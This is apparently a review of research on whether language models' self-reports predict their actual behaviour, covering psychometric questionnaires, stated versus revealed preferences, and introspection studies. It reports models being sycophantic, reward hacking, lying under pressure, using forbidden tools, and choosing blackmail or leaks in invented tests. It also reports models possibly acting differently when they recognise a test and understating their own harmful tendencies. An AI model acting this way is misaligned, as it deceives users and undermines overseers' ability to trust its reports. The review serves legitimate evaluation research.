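Even in people, a broad trait rarely correlates above about .20 with a specific act. Intentions do better. When people say whether they intend to do a particular thing, their answers correlate at about .47 with whether they do it. Several of the same researchers therefore tried again with narrower questions. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about attitudes and intentions tied to each task, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in this card game. The average correlations with behaviour were:

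| Task | Questions and task in one conversation | Questions and task in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking with cards | .22 | .12 |
| Social bias | −.59 | −.66 |

Big Five scores had correlations close to zero with all of these tasks, even when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, so the narrower questions predicted behaviour better. But a model that does the task in the same conversation can read its earlier answers and act consistently with them. The questions may also have influenced the models directly. Each set described a policy, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains, and the models tended to adopt whichever policy they had been asked to evaluate.

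The second column matters more, because someone who asks a model about its habits usually wants to know about other conversations. In that column, the relationship for sycophancy disappeared. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive average correlation across tasks. The correlation for Qwen3-235B, which had stood out in the earlier study, fell from .72 to −.14.

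When a model reported a stronger intention to avoid social bias, its answers were more stereotyped. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern. A user who relied on the self-reports would have trusted the models more when they were more biased.

This study also compared each model with itself under different settings. It shows that narrow questions can detect differences that broad ones miss, but it does not show whether models differ from each other in the ways their answers indicate.

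### From statements to situations

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, compared 25 models with each other on four traits: empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They began with 260 statements from published questionnaires, dropped those that made no sense for a chatbot, and reworded the remaining 155 to be about giving advice. For example, a statement about imagining yourself in the position of someone who has upset you became a recommendation that other people do this.

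Each statement then became the basis for 16 situational judgement tests. These are short scenarios with two possible actions, one that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked every scenario, and the researchers kept the 2,262 that all three approved. Ten more people then chose the action they preferred in each.

In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or their work schedule. All ten people preferred to wait, but Grok 4 told the user to book.

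The models rated their agreement with the statements and, separately, advised the user in each scenario 20 times. They could reply in their own words but had to recommend one action, and an LLM judge identified which one. This is easier than rating a reply's quality, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked a sample of 100.

Taubenfeld and colleagues compared the ratings with the advice only on scenarios where fewer than 70% of people agreed, which excludes the trip to Iceland. When nearly everyone agrees, a model may simply have learned the accepted answer, so its choice is weak evidence of its own tendencies.

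All 25 models rated themselves below 4 for impulsiveness on a scale from 1 to 7, but most of them recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the scenarios. For each of the four traits, the models' self-ratings were also often poor predictors of how they ranked in the scenarios.

The large apparent bias in the impulsiveness result may not be real, because the two measures have different units. A rating of 3 out of 7 doesn't imply that a model will act impulsively in any particular share of dilemmas. People were also divided about these scenarios, so the impulsive option must often have been attractive. Someone who is seldom impulsive in ordinary life could reasonably choose it more than half the time.

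Differences in units can't explain the mismatch in rankings. Random variation between replies is also unlikely to explain it, because the average model gave the same advice more than 90% of the time, even when people were evenly split.

### Questions written for models

Psychologists developed all these traits to describe people. Models may differ from each other in consistent ways that words such as "extraverted" and "impulsive" don't capture. If so, a poor match between a model's answers and its behaviour would show that the questionnaire was unsuited to models, however accurately they can describe their own behaviour.

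To test this objection, Contreras wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as agreeing too readily, refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers that nobody asked for. The 25 models, from 17 developers, answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Contreras then kept 100 direct statements that models answered in similar ways, and these formed five scales.

To record behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests that gave the models a chance to show these tendencies without requiring them to. Each model replied to each request five times, which produced 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies, and three LLM judges rated all of them. The correlations across the 25 models were:

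| Scale | What a high score claims | Self-report and people's ratings (95% interval) | People's ratings and judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user, organises its answers, engages | .18 (−.21 to .46) | .59 |
| Deference | Keeps to the request and withholds judgement | −.10 (−.54 to .23) | .25 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests | −.14 (−.49 to .16) | .63 |
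| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | .10 (−.33 to .47) | .55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, introductions and offers of help | .40 (−.18 to .70) | .53 |
| Average | | .09 (−.07 to .18) | .51 |

People and judges agreed moderately well about how the models behaved, so there were real differences for the questionnaires to measure. But the models' own answers were almost unrelated to people's ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as much more guarded than average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it as slightly more guarded.

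Noise in the ratings explains only part of the weak agreement between the models' self-reports and people's ratings. Each model's score was based on a median of 37 ratings, and the reliability of these scores ranged from .31 to .62. Even perfect self-reports could then have reached correlations of only about .55 to .78, according to the formula for noisy measures. But the correlation was −.14 for guardedness, which people rated most reliably.

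Verbosity was the partial exception, with a correlation of .40, about 71% of the highest value that the noise allowed. Yet self-rated verbosity correlated at only .12 with the number of words per reply. This is partly because the items mostly concern unrequested extras, such as disclaimers and offers of further help, which even a short reply can contain. Self-rated verbosity correlated at .35 with how often models offered further help, although the interval, from .01 to .64, is consistent with almost no relationship.

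With 25 models, most of the intervals are wide. The average correlation is the most certain result, because its interval excludes values above about .18. Correlations for single scales are much less certain. The true correlation for responsiveness could be .46, which is higher than for most human self-reports, and the one for verbosity could be zero. Contreras also found that leaving out any one developer's models didn't change the conclusions.

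In Contreras's study, the mismatch remained when the questions were about things chatbots do, which answers much of the objection about human scales, but not all of it. Contreras formed the scales by grouping statements that models answered alike, and the behaviours themselves may not go together. Shweder and D'Andrade had the same worry about people's ratings. Contreras's Responsiveness scale, for example, combines items from 11 of the 12 areas the study was meant to cover, and looks like a general claim to be a good assistant. Separate questions about each behaviour might have matched the record better.

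### Consistent answers can still be wrong

By the usual standards for questionnaires, Contreras's scales are excellent. All five have a Cronbach's alpha of at least .93. Alpha measures how closely the answers to a scale's items go together. For a scale with k items and an average correlation of r between them, it is roughly:

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The guardedness scale has 16 items. If the average correlation between them is .48, alpha is 16 × .48 / (1 + 15 × .48) = .94, which is what Contreras found. Moderately related items can therefore give a very high alpha if there are enough of them. The formula also contains nothing about behaviour, so if some models always claim to be cautious and others always claim to be relaxed, alpha will be high even if they all refuse the same requests.

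The alphas are also high partly because Contreras had kept the items that correlated with each other. They stayed just as high in the half of the runs that Contreras had not used to choose the items, but those runs came from the same 25 models. This confirms that the models answer consistently across runs, but not that new models would answer in the same pattern.

Models could give such consistent answers by recognising what each item is about. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested this with eight models whose calculations can be inspected. The models completed two questionnaires about values, such as kindness and power, and two about the Big Five traits. The researchers then calculated how likely each model was to produce each of five ready-made replies to 104 real requests. Earlier research had linked these replies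 to values and traits by having people complete similar questionnaires and rate how close the replies were to their own thinking.

For each model, the researchers ranked the values and traits by how strongly they appeared in its questionnaire answers, and again by how strongly they appeared in its likely replies. The two questionnaires about values gave similar rankings (average correlation .74), as did the two about personality (.77). The average correlations between the questionnaire rankings and the reply rankings were only .11 to .31. Correlations for single models ranged from −.80 to .90 on one of the personality questionnaires, but these mean little because a ranking of five traits can change greatly by chance.

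Models could usually tell which trait a questionnaire item measured, scoring .69 to .83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They scored only .09 at telling which trait a reply reflected. A reply about whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema trip, for example, can be related to agreeableness without containing any word for it.

To test whether recognition caused the consistency, Song and colleagues reworded the items to hide what they measured. For instance, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variation in the models' answers to the original personality items, and 24% after rewording. The drop for the values questionnaire was smaller, from 53% to 43%, and could have been chance. Obvious wording therefore seems to explain some of the models' consistency,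 at least on the personality questionnaire.

The grouping by values and traits disappeared in the models' likely replies, but it was also faint when the researchers scored the same replies by people's ratings. Values then explained only 8% of the variation, compared with about 2% for random groupings. Replies to real requests are messy, which makes the lack of a pattern in the models less striking.

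The probability a model assigns to a ready-made reply is also an indirect measure of what it would write itself. But comparing questionnaire answers with ready-made replies can work in principle, because people's answers did predict which replies they found close to their own thinking.

The questionnaires were also misleading about role-play. When Song and colleagues told models to answer as, say, an elderly person or a left-wing one, their questionnaire answers mostly shifted in the direction in which real people in those groups differ from others. The models' likely replies also shifted, but in directions unrelated to those differences.

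### Why LLM judges agreed with the self-reports

On Contreras's responsiveness scale, the models' self-ratings had a correlation of .53 with the judges' ratings of their replies, but only .18 with people's ratings. A researcher who had used only the judges, as many do to save money, would have concluded that models rate their own responsiveness accurately.

The most likely explanation is that the judges and the models share an idea of what a good assistant is like, since the judges are also language models, trained in similar ways. If a style of reply fits that idea but doesn't impress human readers, models that write in that style may also describe themselves as responsive, and the judges will rate them as responsive too. Nobody has tested this directly.

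Contreras ruled out some simpler explanations. No judge rated models from its own developer, so judges could not favour related models. The correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings rose to .67 when Contreras adjusted for the length, neat formatting and enthusiasm of replies, so the judges were not merely responding to these features.

Chance is harder to rule out. The difference between .53 and .18 was only just statistically significant (p = .04), and Contreras did not correct the test for the study's other comparisons. A second check was inconclusive. If self-reports, judges' ratings and people's ratings were all noisy measures of one quality, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should be at least the product of the other two correlations, or .53 × .59 = .31. It was only .18, which suggests that judges' ratings and self-reports share something that people's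 ratings lack. But with 25 models, a shortfall of that size could easily be due to chance.

The pattern also held only for responsiveness. For guardedness, the self-reports correlated at −.11 with the judges, about as low as with people. Judges may be most likely to share a model's view of itself when the quality being rated is vague and flattering.

Adding more model judges wouldn't correct a bias they share, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between them. Judges with the same preference can agree and still be wrong, so a researcher needs people to rate at least some of the replies to detect a shared bias. This risk is smaller when a judge has a narrow task, such as deciding whether a reply recommends booking a trip or waiting.

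### What happens when a model may answer "it depends"

The size of the mismatch also depends on whether models have to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity, in 24 models. To measure stated preferences, they first asked each model which of two values mattered more. They then inferred revealed preferences from the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas, where each action served different values. For each model, they ranked the values by both measures and correlated the rankings.

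In one version, models always had to pick a side. In another, they could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" when comparing the values, and these neutral answers didn't count towards the ranking. The change raised the correlation for many models, including Llama 3.1 405B, where it rose from about .2 to about .7.

A model may firmly rank truthfulness above creativity but have no stable preference between privacy and respect. If it has to choose between privacy and respect, its answer may depend on something trivial, such as which option comes first. Allowing neutral answers removes such pairs, so the ranking is based on the model's clearest stated preferences.

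But when models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Many gave neutral answers most of the time, which left few choices for ranking the values. A model that answered neutrally in 98% of the dilemmas would leave only 60 choices for ranking 16 values. Discarding the neutral answers also leaves out part of a model's behaviour, because "it depends" is still a reply to a user who asks for advice.

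A researcher could therefore report that Llama 3.1 405B acts on its stated values fairly well or hardly at all, depending on the options the model was given. The figure of .7 applies when the model has to make a decision, and only to values on which it took a position.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by adding each model's own ranking of the values to its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This narrowed the gap for a few models but widened it for many others, including all the Claude models tested.

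### When stated preferences do predict behaviour

The strongest evidence that models' answers can predict their behaviour comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five models which they preferred in each of the 2,556 pairs of 72 entities that a user might donate to. In separate conversations, a user asked which entity in each pair to support. The models' rankings by stated preference correlated at .94 to .98 with their rankings by advice. When the user instead wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 of the entities, the correlations were .80 to .91.

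Those correlations are higher than any average correlation between answers and behaviour in the other studies, and shared context can't explain them, because the models couldn't see their earlier answers. However, "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

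The models' refusals are better evidence, because nobody had asked about them. Models often declined to recommend a donation, and Slama and colleagues counted how many attempts it took to get an answer. All five models refused more often when the choice involved entities they preferred less, with correlations of .57 to .83. Three of the models nearly always gave the reason that donating was a personal decision when they refused with the most preferred entities, but only 51% to 61% of the time with the least preferred.

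These correlations are across entities within one model, whereas Contreras's are across models. A model could accurately report which of 72 entities it favours and still be unable to report whether it is more cautious than other models, since that would require information about how the others behave. The preference questions were also about specific choices rather than how often the models did something.

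Preferences had much less effect on how well the models did a task. Slama and colleagues gave them reading questions and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money went to entities they preferred, one showed signs of the opposite, and two showed no clear difference. In one of the first two, the correlation between preference and accuracy was .64, but accuracy ranged only from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred, a difference too small for a user to notice.

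Training models to be helpful may outweigh any preference about who benefits. Or the preferences may be loose associations from the training text that can settle a choice between two names but don't affect much else. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found similarly orderly preferences in seven other models, where a ranking fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94% of the rest. Those preferences still did not work as incentives.

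Slama and colleagues also tried longer tasks, in which models used tools to find information or solve computer security puzzles, and found no effect of preference. But they could test only ten entities per model, with five attempts at each task, so they might have missed an effect as small as the one on the reading questions.

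## Whether a model's self-description is about that model

Most drivers slow down in fog, so a driver who says "I slow down in fog" is probably right, even if he has never noticed how he drives. A language model could likewise describe itself correctly by describing AI assistants in general. The models in AgentHabit may have done this, since their answers fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as their own.

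To test whether a model knows anything about itself in particular, Blandfort and Pawar asked the same question twice, once about the model and once about AI agents in general (a generic-agent question). If the model has self-knowledge, its answer about itself should be closer to its behaviour than its answer about agents in general. They also checked whether the model's answer about itself fit its own behaviour better than it fit other models' behaviour.

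### Nine tests of behaviour

They studied nine models, of which three (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) were frontier models, the most capable class. They ran these three both with and without a stage of reasoning before the answer, and counted each version separately, which gave 12 entries. Nine tests recorded how often each model did something under various conditions, where a condition is one type of situation:

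| Test | What the researchers counted | What one condition is |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees | An academic subject |
| Knowledge | Answering correctly | An academic subject |
| Reward hacking | Choosing an answer it believes is wrong because it earns more points | An academic subject |
| Discrimination | Deciding differently for different groups of people | A kind of decision and a group |
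| Forbidden tools | Using a forbidden tool under growing pressure | A task |
| Airline rules | Making a change to a booking that the rules forbid | A task |
| Airline transfers | Passing the customer to a human | A task |
| Lying | Contradicting its stated belief under pressure | A topic and a style of prompt |
| Misalignment | Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die, in invented scenarios | A combination of goal and threat |

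In the sycophancy test, a model answered 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 subjects, and after each answer the user insisted that another option was right. The sycophancy rate for a subject is the share of correct answers that the model then gave up. For the self-report, the researchers described the situation to the model and asked it how many times in 100 it would switch to the user's answer. They used 34 subjects to choose the wording of their questions, recorded their predictions, and took their results from the other 23.

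### Scoring a prediction

An invented model with four subjects shows how the scoring works:

| Subject | Recorded rate | Model's answer about itself | Its answer about AI agents in general | Other models' average recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 40% | 0% | 30% | 20% |
| History | 30% | 0% | 35% | 15% |
| Biology | 20% | 0% | 15% | 10% |
| Algebra | 10% | 0% | 20% | 5% |
| Correlation with the record | | None | .71 | 1 |
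| Signed bias (points) | | −25 | 0 | −12.5 |

Here the correlation is across conditions, so it shows whether predictions are higher for the conditions in which the model gives way more often. A negative signed bias means the predictions were too low. If a model gives the same answer for every subject, the correlation is undefined, and Blandfort and Pawar counted it as 0. In this example, a researcher could rank the subjects perfectly from the other models' records without asking this model anything.

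If a model's true rate is 30%, the rate measured from 20 questions has a sampling error of about 10 percentage points. The noise ceiling, c, which limits even a perfect predictor, is the square root of the reliability of the rates. Blandfort and Pawar estimated it by simulating repeated measurements. They left out a model's results on a test if the reliability was below .50 (a ceiling of about .71).

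They then estimated how much of each model's behaviour was specific to that model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between one model's rates and the average rates of the other models. If r is .6 and c is .75, we would expect a correlation of .6/.75 = .8 without the noise in this model's rates. The square of .8 is .64, so this model shares 64% of the reliable variance between conditions with the other models, and the remaining 36% is specific to it.

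The share was only about .04 for knowledge, because models do badly on much the same subjects, and about .10 for reward hacking. It was .62 for forbidden tools, .69 for airline transfers, .76 for discrimination and about .97 for airline rules. These figures are upper limits on what a model could know about itself, since it may be unable to report some of its peculiarities. But models still had plenty of individual behaviour to report on most of the tests.

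### What the answers predicted

Averaged over models and tests, the correlations with recorded behaviour were:

| Information available | Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | Model's answer about itself | .04 |
| Description of the situation | Model's answer about AI agents in general | .16 |
| Model's record on other conditions | Model's answer about itself | .19 |
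| Model's record on other conditions | Outside analyst | .28 |
| Exact test questions | Model's answer about itself | .24 |
| Exact test questions | Model's answer about AI agents in general | .28 |
| Exact test questions | Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | .35 |
| Other models' records on the same conditions | Average of those records | .53 |

Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would give up a correct answer 0% of the time in every subject. When it was given the exact questions, its predictions had a correlation of .20 with its behaviour. The average of the other models' rates of giving up correct answers had a correlation of .37 with Llama's behaviour.

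More information clearly helped the models predict their behaviour, but asking them about themselves rather than about a generic agent did not. With the exact questions, asking about a generic agent worked slightly better, and the 95% interval for the difference suggests that any advantage from asking a model about itself was at most about .03.

Two of the comparisons in the table are unfair to the models because the outside analyst was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which may have been better at spotting patterns. So Blandfort and Pawar also had the six smaller models read both their own records and each other's. The models' predictions correlated with behaviour at .24 when they read their own records and .25 when they read another model's, so having produced a record gave a model no advantage in interpreting it.

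Comparing a model's answers with the average of several models' answers is also unfair, because averaging cancels some of the errors in each. A fairer test is whether one model's answers fit its own behaviour better than they fit other models' behaviour. With the exact questions, the answers correlated at .27 with the model's own behaviour and .25 with that of other models. In the preparatory work, the first correlation exceeded the second by much more on two tests, by .21 for forbidden tools and .17 for knowledge. On the conditions held back for the final results, these differences were −.11 and .03.

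The correlation of .53 shows how well one could predict a model's behaviour by assuming that it behaves like its peers. Self-reports don't have to meet that standard, because making the prediction requires someone to have already run the same test on other models.

### Stating a policy or estimating a frequency

The generic-agent question might have done well because the description of the situation still addressed the model as "you". A model asked about AI agents in general could have imagined itself in the situation and reported what it would do. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the descriptions without the word "you", then asked the six smaller models about themselves and about a typical AI assistant. The two questions did about equally well, with correlations of .07 and .06. With the exact test questions, the correlations were .37 and .38.

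With "you" left in the description, answers about AI agents in general did better than answers about the model itself (.19 compared with .11). The models seem to have treated the two questions as different in kind. When asked what they would do, they answered exactly 0 in 72% of cases, often stating a policy such as "I would not". When asked about AI agents in general, they estimated a frequency more often, and 49% of their answers were 0. A policy of never giving in to users is the same for law and algebra, so it can't help predict in which subjects the model will give in more.

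### The favourable bias

Models also predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. The average gap of 15 percentage points on the six tests of harmful behaviour (95% interval 11 to 19) came from questions that gave only a description, and it fell to 9 points (7 to 12) when models saw the exact questions. With only a description, the average errors on these tests and on the knowledge test were:

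| Test | Error about itself (points) | Error about AI agents in general (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 | −32 |
| Misalignment | −33 | −17 | −17 |
| Lying | −34 | −19 | −14 |
| Sycophancy | −8 | +5 | −13 |
| Forbidden tools | −42 | −35 | −6 |
| Airline rules | −12 | −5 | −6 |
| Knowledge | −8 | −15 | +7 |

Some differences don't match the other columns exactly because of rounding. On the knowledge test, where a high rate is good, models predicted higher rates for themselves than for other agents, so they weren't just giving lower numbers whenever a question was about them. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the final results, so it deserves a little less weight than their planned comparisons.

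A less flattering answer isn't always more accurate. On reward hacking, models were almost exactly right about their own average rate and far too pessimistic about AI agents in general. Across all nine tests, the typical size of the error was 25 points for answers about the model and 27 for answers about agents in general. A developer who wanted to know a particular rate would therefore gain little accuracy by asking about agents in general instead, although doing so would remove much of the favourable bias.

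Training may be one source of this bias. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, compared 67 models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Agreement with warm statements such as "even little things can make me happy" rose in 62 of them, by an average of .20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Statements about distress, flaws and questionable ambitions showed no such general change, but some models rejected them only when answering as themselves. In a separate group of 41 models, the quarter least likely to claim such things scored .19 on the distress statements as themselves and .47 when playing a person. Both sets of answers may have been accurate, since people do feel distress and nobody had a record of what the models felt. The results show, as Blandfort and Pawar also found, that models can produce unfavourable answers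 that they don't give about themselves.

If models' self-reports conceal sensitive behaviour, asking indirectly might reveal it. Survey researchers ask indirectly with a list experiment, in which respondents say only how many of the listed acts they would perform. Some respondents get a list that includes the sensitive act, and others get the same list without it. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the rate of the sensitive act. Blandfort and Pawar used this method with six models on four tests, and the estimated rates had a correlation of .00 with the models' behaviour (95% interval −.09 to .10).

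Another approach is to ask for a choice instead of a rate. Okada and colleagues had reduced flattering answers by making models choose between two equally desirable statements. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models which of two situations was more likely to lead them to act in a certain way, the choices correlated at .22 with behaviour, compared with .04 for plain self-report. On the test of whether they would use a forbidden tool, the models had all said they never would, but their choices still correlated at .21 with behaviour. The choices evidently reflected some information that the percentages did not, though it could have been about AI assistants in general.

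Explaining a test more fully could make the denials stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at first predicted an average reward-hacking rate of 75%. Once the description made clear that reward hacking meant picking a wrong answer to get points, its prediction fell to 0%.

### Whether more capable models do better

Blandfort and Pawar compared the frontier models with the smaller ones on four tests where all the models showed enough variation. The correlation between plain self-reports and behaviour was only .02 higher for the frontier models (95% interval −.12 to .17). The study therefore detected no gain, but it can't rule out one of .17, which would be large compared with the overall average of .04. Across all 12 entries, models with more knowledge tended to give more accurate self-reports (r = .48), but this could be chance with so few entries.

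When shown the exact questions, frontier models predicted smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. Reasoning before answering improved GPT-5.5's predictions about AI agents in general by .26, but its predictions about itself by only .06. We would expect these results if better models were better at interpreting the test questions but had no more self-knowledge.

### What could have hidden self-knowledge

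Even a model that knew its habits perfectly might fail these tests if the tests were a poor sample of the situations described. Blandfort and Pawar's results give some reason to suspect this. They had another language model write new scenarios from the same descriptions, then recorded what each model did in them. This behaviour correlated with the test results at only .14, and at .11 when the scenario writer had seen the real test questions. Misalignment was the exception, with a correlation of .56 for scenarios written from the description alone.

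In that case, the models' answers should have matched their behaviour in the new scenarios better than they matched their test results. This happened on the discrimination test (.53 compared with .35), but on reward hacking the answers matched the test results better (.18 compared with −.02), and on sycophancy they matched neither. The problem also largely disappears when the models see the exact questions, and even then they did no better when asked about themselves. Seeing the exact questions helps less on tests with long tasks, because the model sees only the start of the task and has to guess the rest.

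Li and colleagues' results suggest that models can often recognise a test, and they may also behave differently when they do. If a model gives way to users in ordinary use but not in tests, an accurate report of its usual behaviour will be scored as wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 did not choose the harmful action in any of Blandfort and Pawar's 24 misalignment conditions. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models recognised the scenarios or seldom do such things. They left these results out because there were no differences between conditions to predict.

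The model-specific share also depends on which models are compared. Adding close relatives of a model would make the others' average predict it better, so its model-specific share would fall even if its behaviour stayed the same. Some of the individual correlations are based on only seven conditions, so the averages over many models and tests are much more trustworthy than the result for any one model or test.

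### A small signal that remains

One result, however, is consistent with some self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar removed the part of each model's behaviour that the other models' average behaviour could explain, then tested how well the model's own answers predicted the rest. Plain self-reports added nothing detectable. Predictions from the exact questions still had a correlation of .12 with the remaining behaviour (95% interval .05 to .20), mainly because of the correlations for sycophancy (.21) and discrimination (.15).

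This could mean that the models know something about themselves, but it could also come from reading the questions. A person might judge how hard a friend will find a quiz by trying it, and the estimate will then partly reflect the person's own ability. The models seem to do something similar. When six of them predicted how well other named models would do on the knowledge test, their predictions fitted their own scores (.28) better than the other models' scores (.21). So a prediction made by working through a question can reflect the predicting model's own ability, even when it is about another model. But the model needs a test question to work through, and a user who asks how it usually behaves doesn't provide one.

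### Predicting a single answer

Other researchers have asked whether a model can predict its own response to a particular prompt better than another model can. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models, for example, whether a change to a prompt would alter their answer. If a model's answer changes in only 5% of cases, it can be right 95% of the time by always saying no, so they gave models credit only for beating a fixed guess of this kind. Models showed some skill, but made mistakes that look like general knowledge applied to the wrong case. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% probability that its solution to a programming problem would call certain built-in functions, because one of them was "the idiomatic and most common choice". Its solution did so in one of five attempts.

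Zeng and colleagues also trained models to answer such questions and had them predict each other's behaviour. A Qwen model predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model itself did. In another pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, the models had an advantage in predicting how often a change would alter their own answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models on the same examples of how one of them behaved, and the other model predicted that behaviour as well as the model itself did.

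*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion using explanations. It tested whether a model's explanation of its own behaviour helped other models predict that behaviour, and compared it with explanations written by models from other families. The model's own explanations helped more, even when the explanations from other families came from more capable models. Some models might have had this advantage because they could see their own reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, had it too.

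That advantage could still come from similarity, without the model having any special access to its own workings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that each model is most similar to itself. A stricter test would compare the model with a near-copy instead of a model from another family. *Language Models Fail to Introspect* (2025) did this with 21 open models, checking whether their judgements about grammar and likely next words matched the probabilities they assigned to text. A model's judgements predicted its own probabilities no better than one would expect from the judgements of a model with nearly identical knowledge.

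## Self-knowledge found in models, and attempts to train it

Near-copies of a model behave alike in most situations, so there is little one could report about itself that the other could not report about it. But researchers can create such a fact by training a model to behave in an unusual way, and then ask the model how it behaves.

### Describing a trained-in tendency

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models, which means training existing models further on a chosen set of examples. In one task, the examples showed the model making risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller sum for certain. In another, they contained computer code with security flaws. The examples never described the behaviour, but the models could describe it when asked. *Language Models Fail to Introspect* gives "The code I write is insecure" as an example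 of their answers.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated both tasks with open models, whose weights anyone can download. It also repeated a third task, in which a model learns to get the other person in a conversation to say a secret word that the model itself doesn't use.

| What the model learned | Example question | Answers that fitted the training |
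|---|---|---|
| To take risks | "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" | 100% |
| To write insecure code | "Is the code you write vulnerable?" | 85% |
| To get people to say "ring" | "Which word do you want the user to say?" | 66% |
| To get people to say "spring" | The same | 56% |

The perfect score for risk is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks, because choosing between the words "risk" and "safety" resembles choosing between a risky lottery and a safe one. Training a model to choose risk could lead it to answer "risk" even if it has no description of itself.

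Bozoukov and colleagues' other results fit this simple account. Adding one fixed pattern to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, reproduced nearly all the self-descriptions with no further training. The patterns for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and swapping them produced fitting answers only 10% to 22% of the time. So each self-description came with its own behaviour, and the training did not activate a general ability to describe oneself.

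An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, described in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), is harder to explain in this way. Plunkett's team trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the features of a decision, for example by treating a flat's noise as three times as important as its light. The models then reported the weights accurately. General knowledge about AI assistants can't supply randomly chosen weights, so the models must have learned something about themselves. They may have stored it during training rather than observed themselves deciding, but a stored fact is enough for someone who only wants to know how a model behaves.

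### Predicting one response

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, also compared models' predictions of their own responses with other models' predictions of those responses. They asked about a property of the response, because a model asked for the response itself could just give it. One question asked for the response's second character, which would be "u" if the model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". Others asked whether the response would be an even number, or would favour the wealthier option. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

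At first they did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on six sets of prompts that they had left out of the training:

| Model whose responses were predicted | Correct predictions by that model | Correct predictions by the other model |
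|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Llama predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o predicted it. Ability can't explain this, because GPT-4o was the more capable model. A shortage of examples can't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, an older model, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

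Two further checks suggest that the models hadn't just memorised facts about themselves. The first tested whether they could predict the probabilities of their own responses. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. When asked to predict the second character of its answer, it should say "a" 70% of the time. The training examples contained only each model's most likely response, but on a task like this, the average error in Llama's predicted probabilities still fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points. The other model's predictions of Llama had an average error of 21.3 points. Llama improved less on most other properties.

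In the second check, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o again, on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these examples asked the model about itself. The training also changed its responses to other prompts. Where its responses had changed, its predictions of them matched the new ones 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%.

Binder and colleagues suspect that a model answers such questions by simulation, internally working out its response to the prompt and then the property. This would explain why the models failed when the response was long, since a single forward pass can work out the next word but probably not a whole film review. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of their response.

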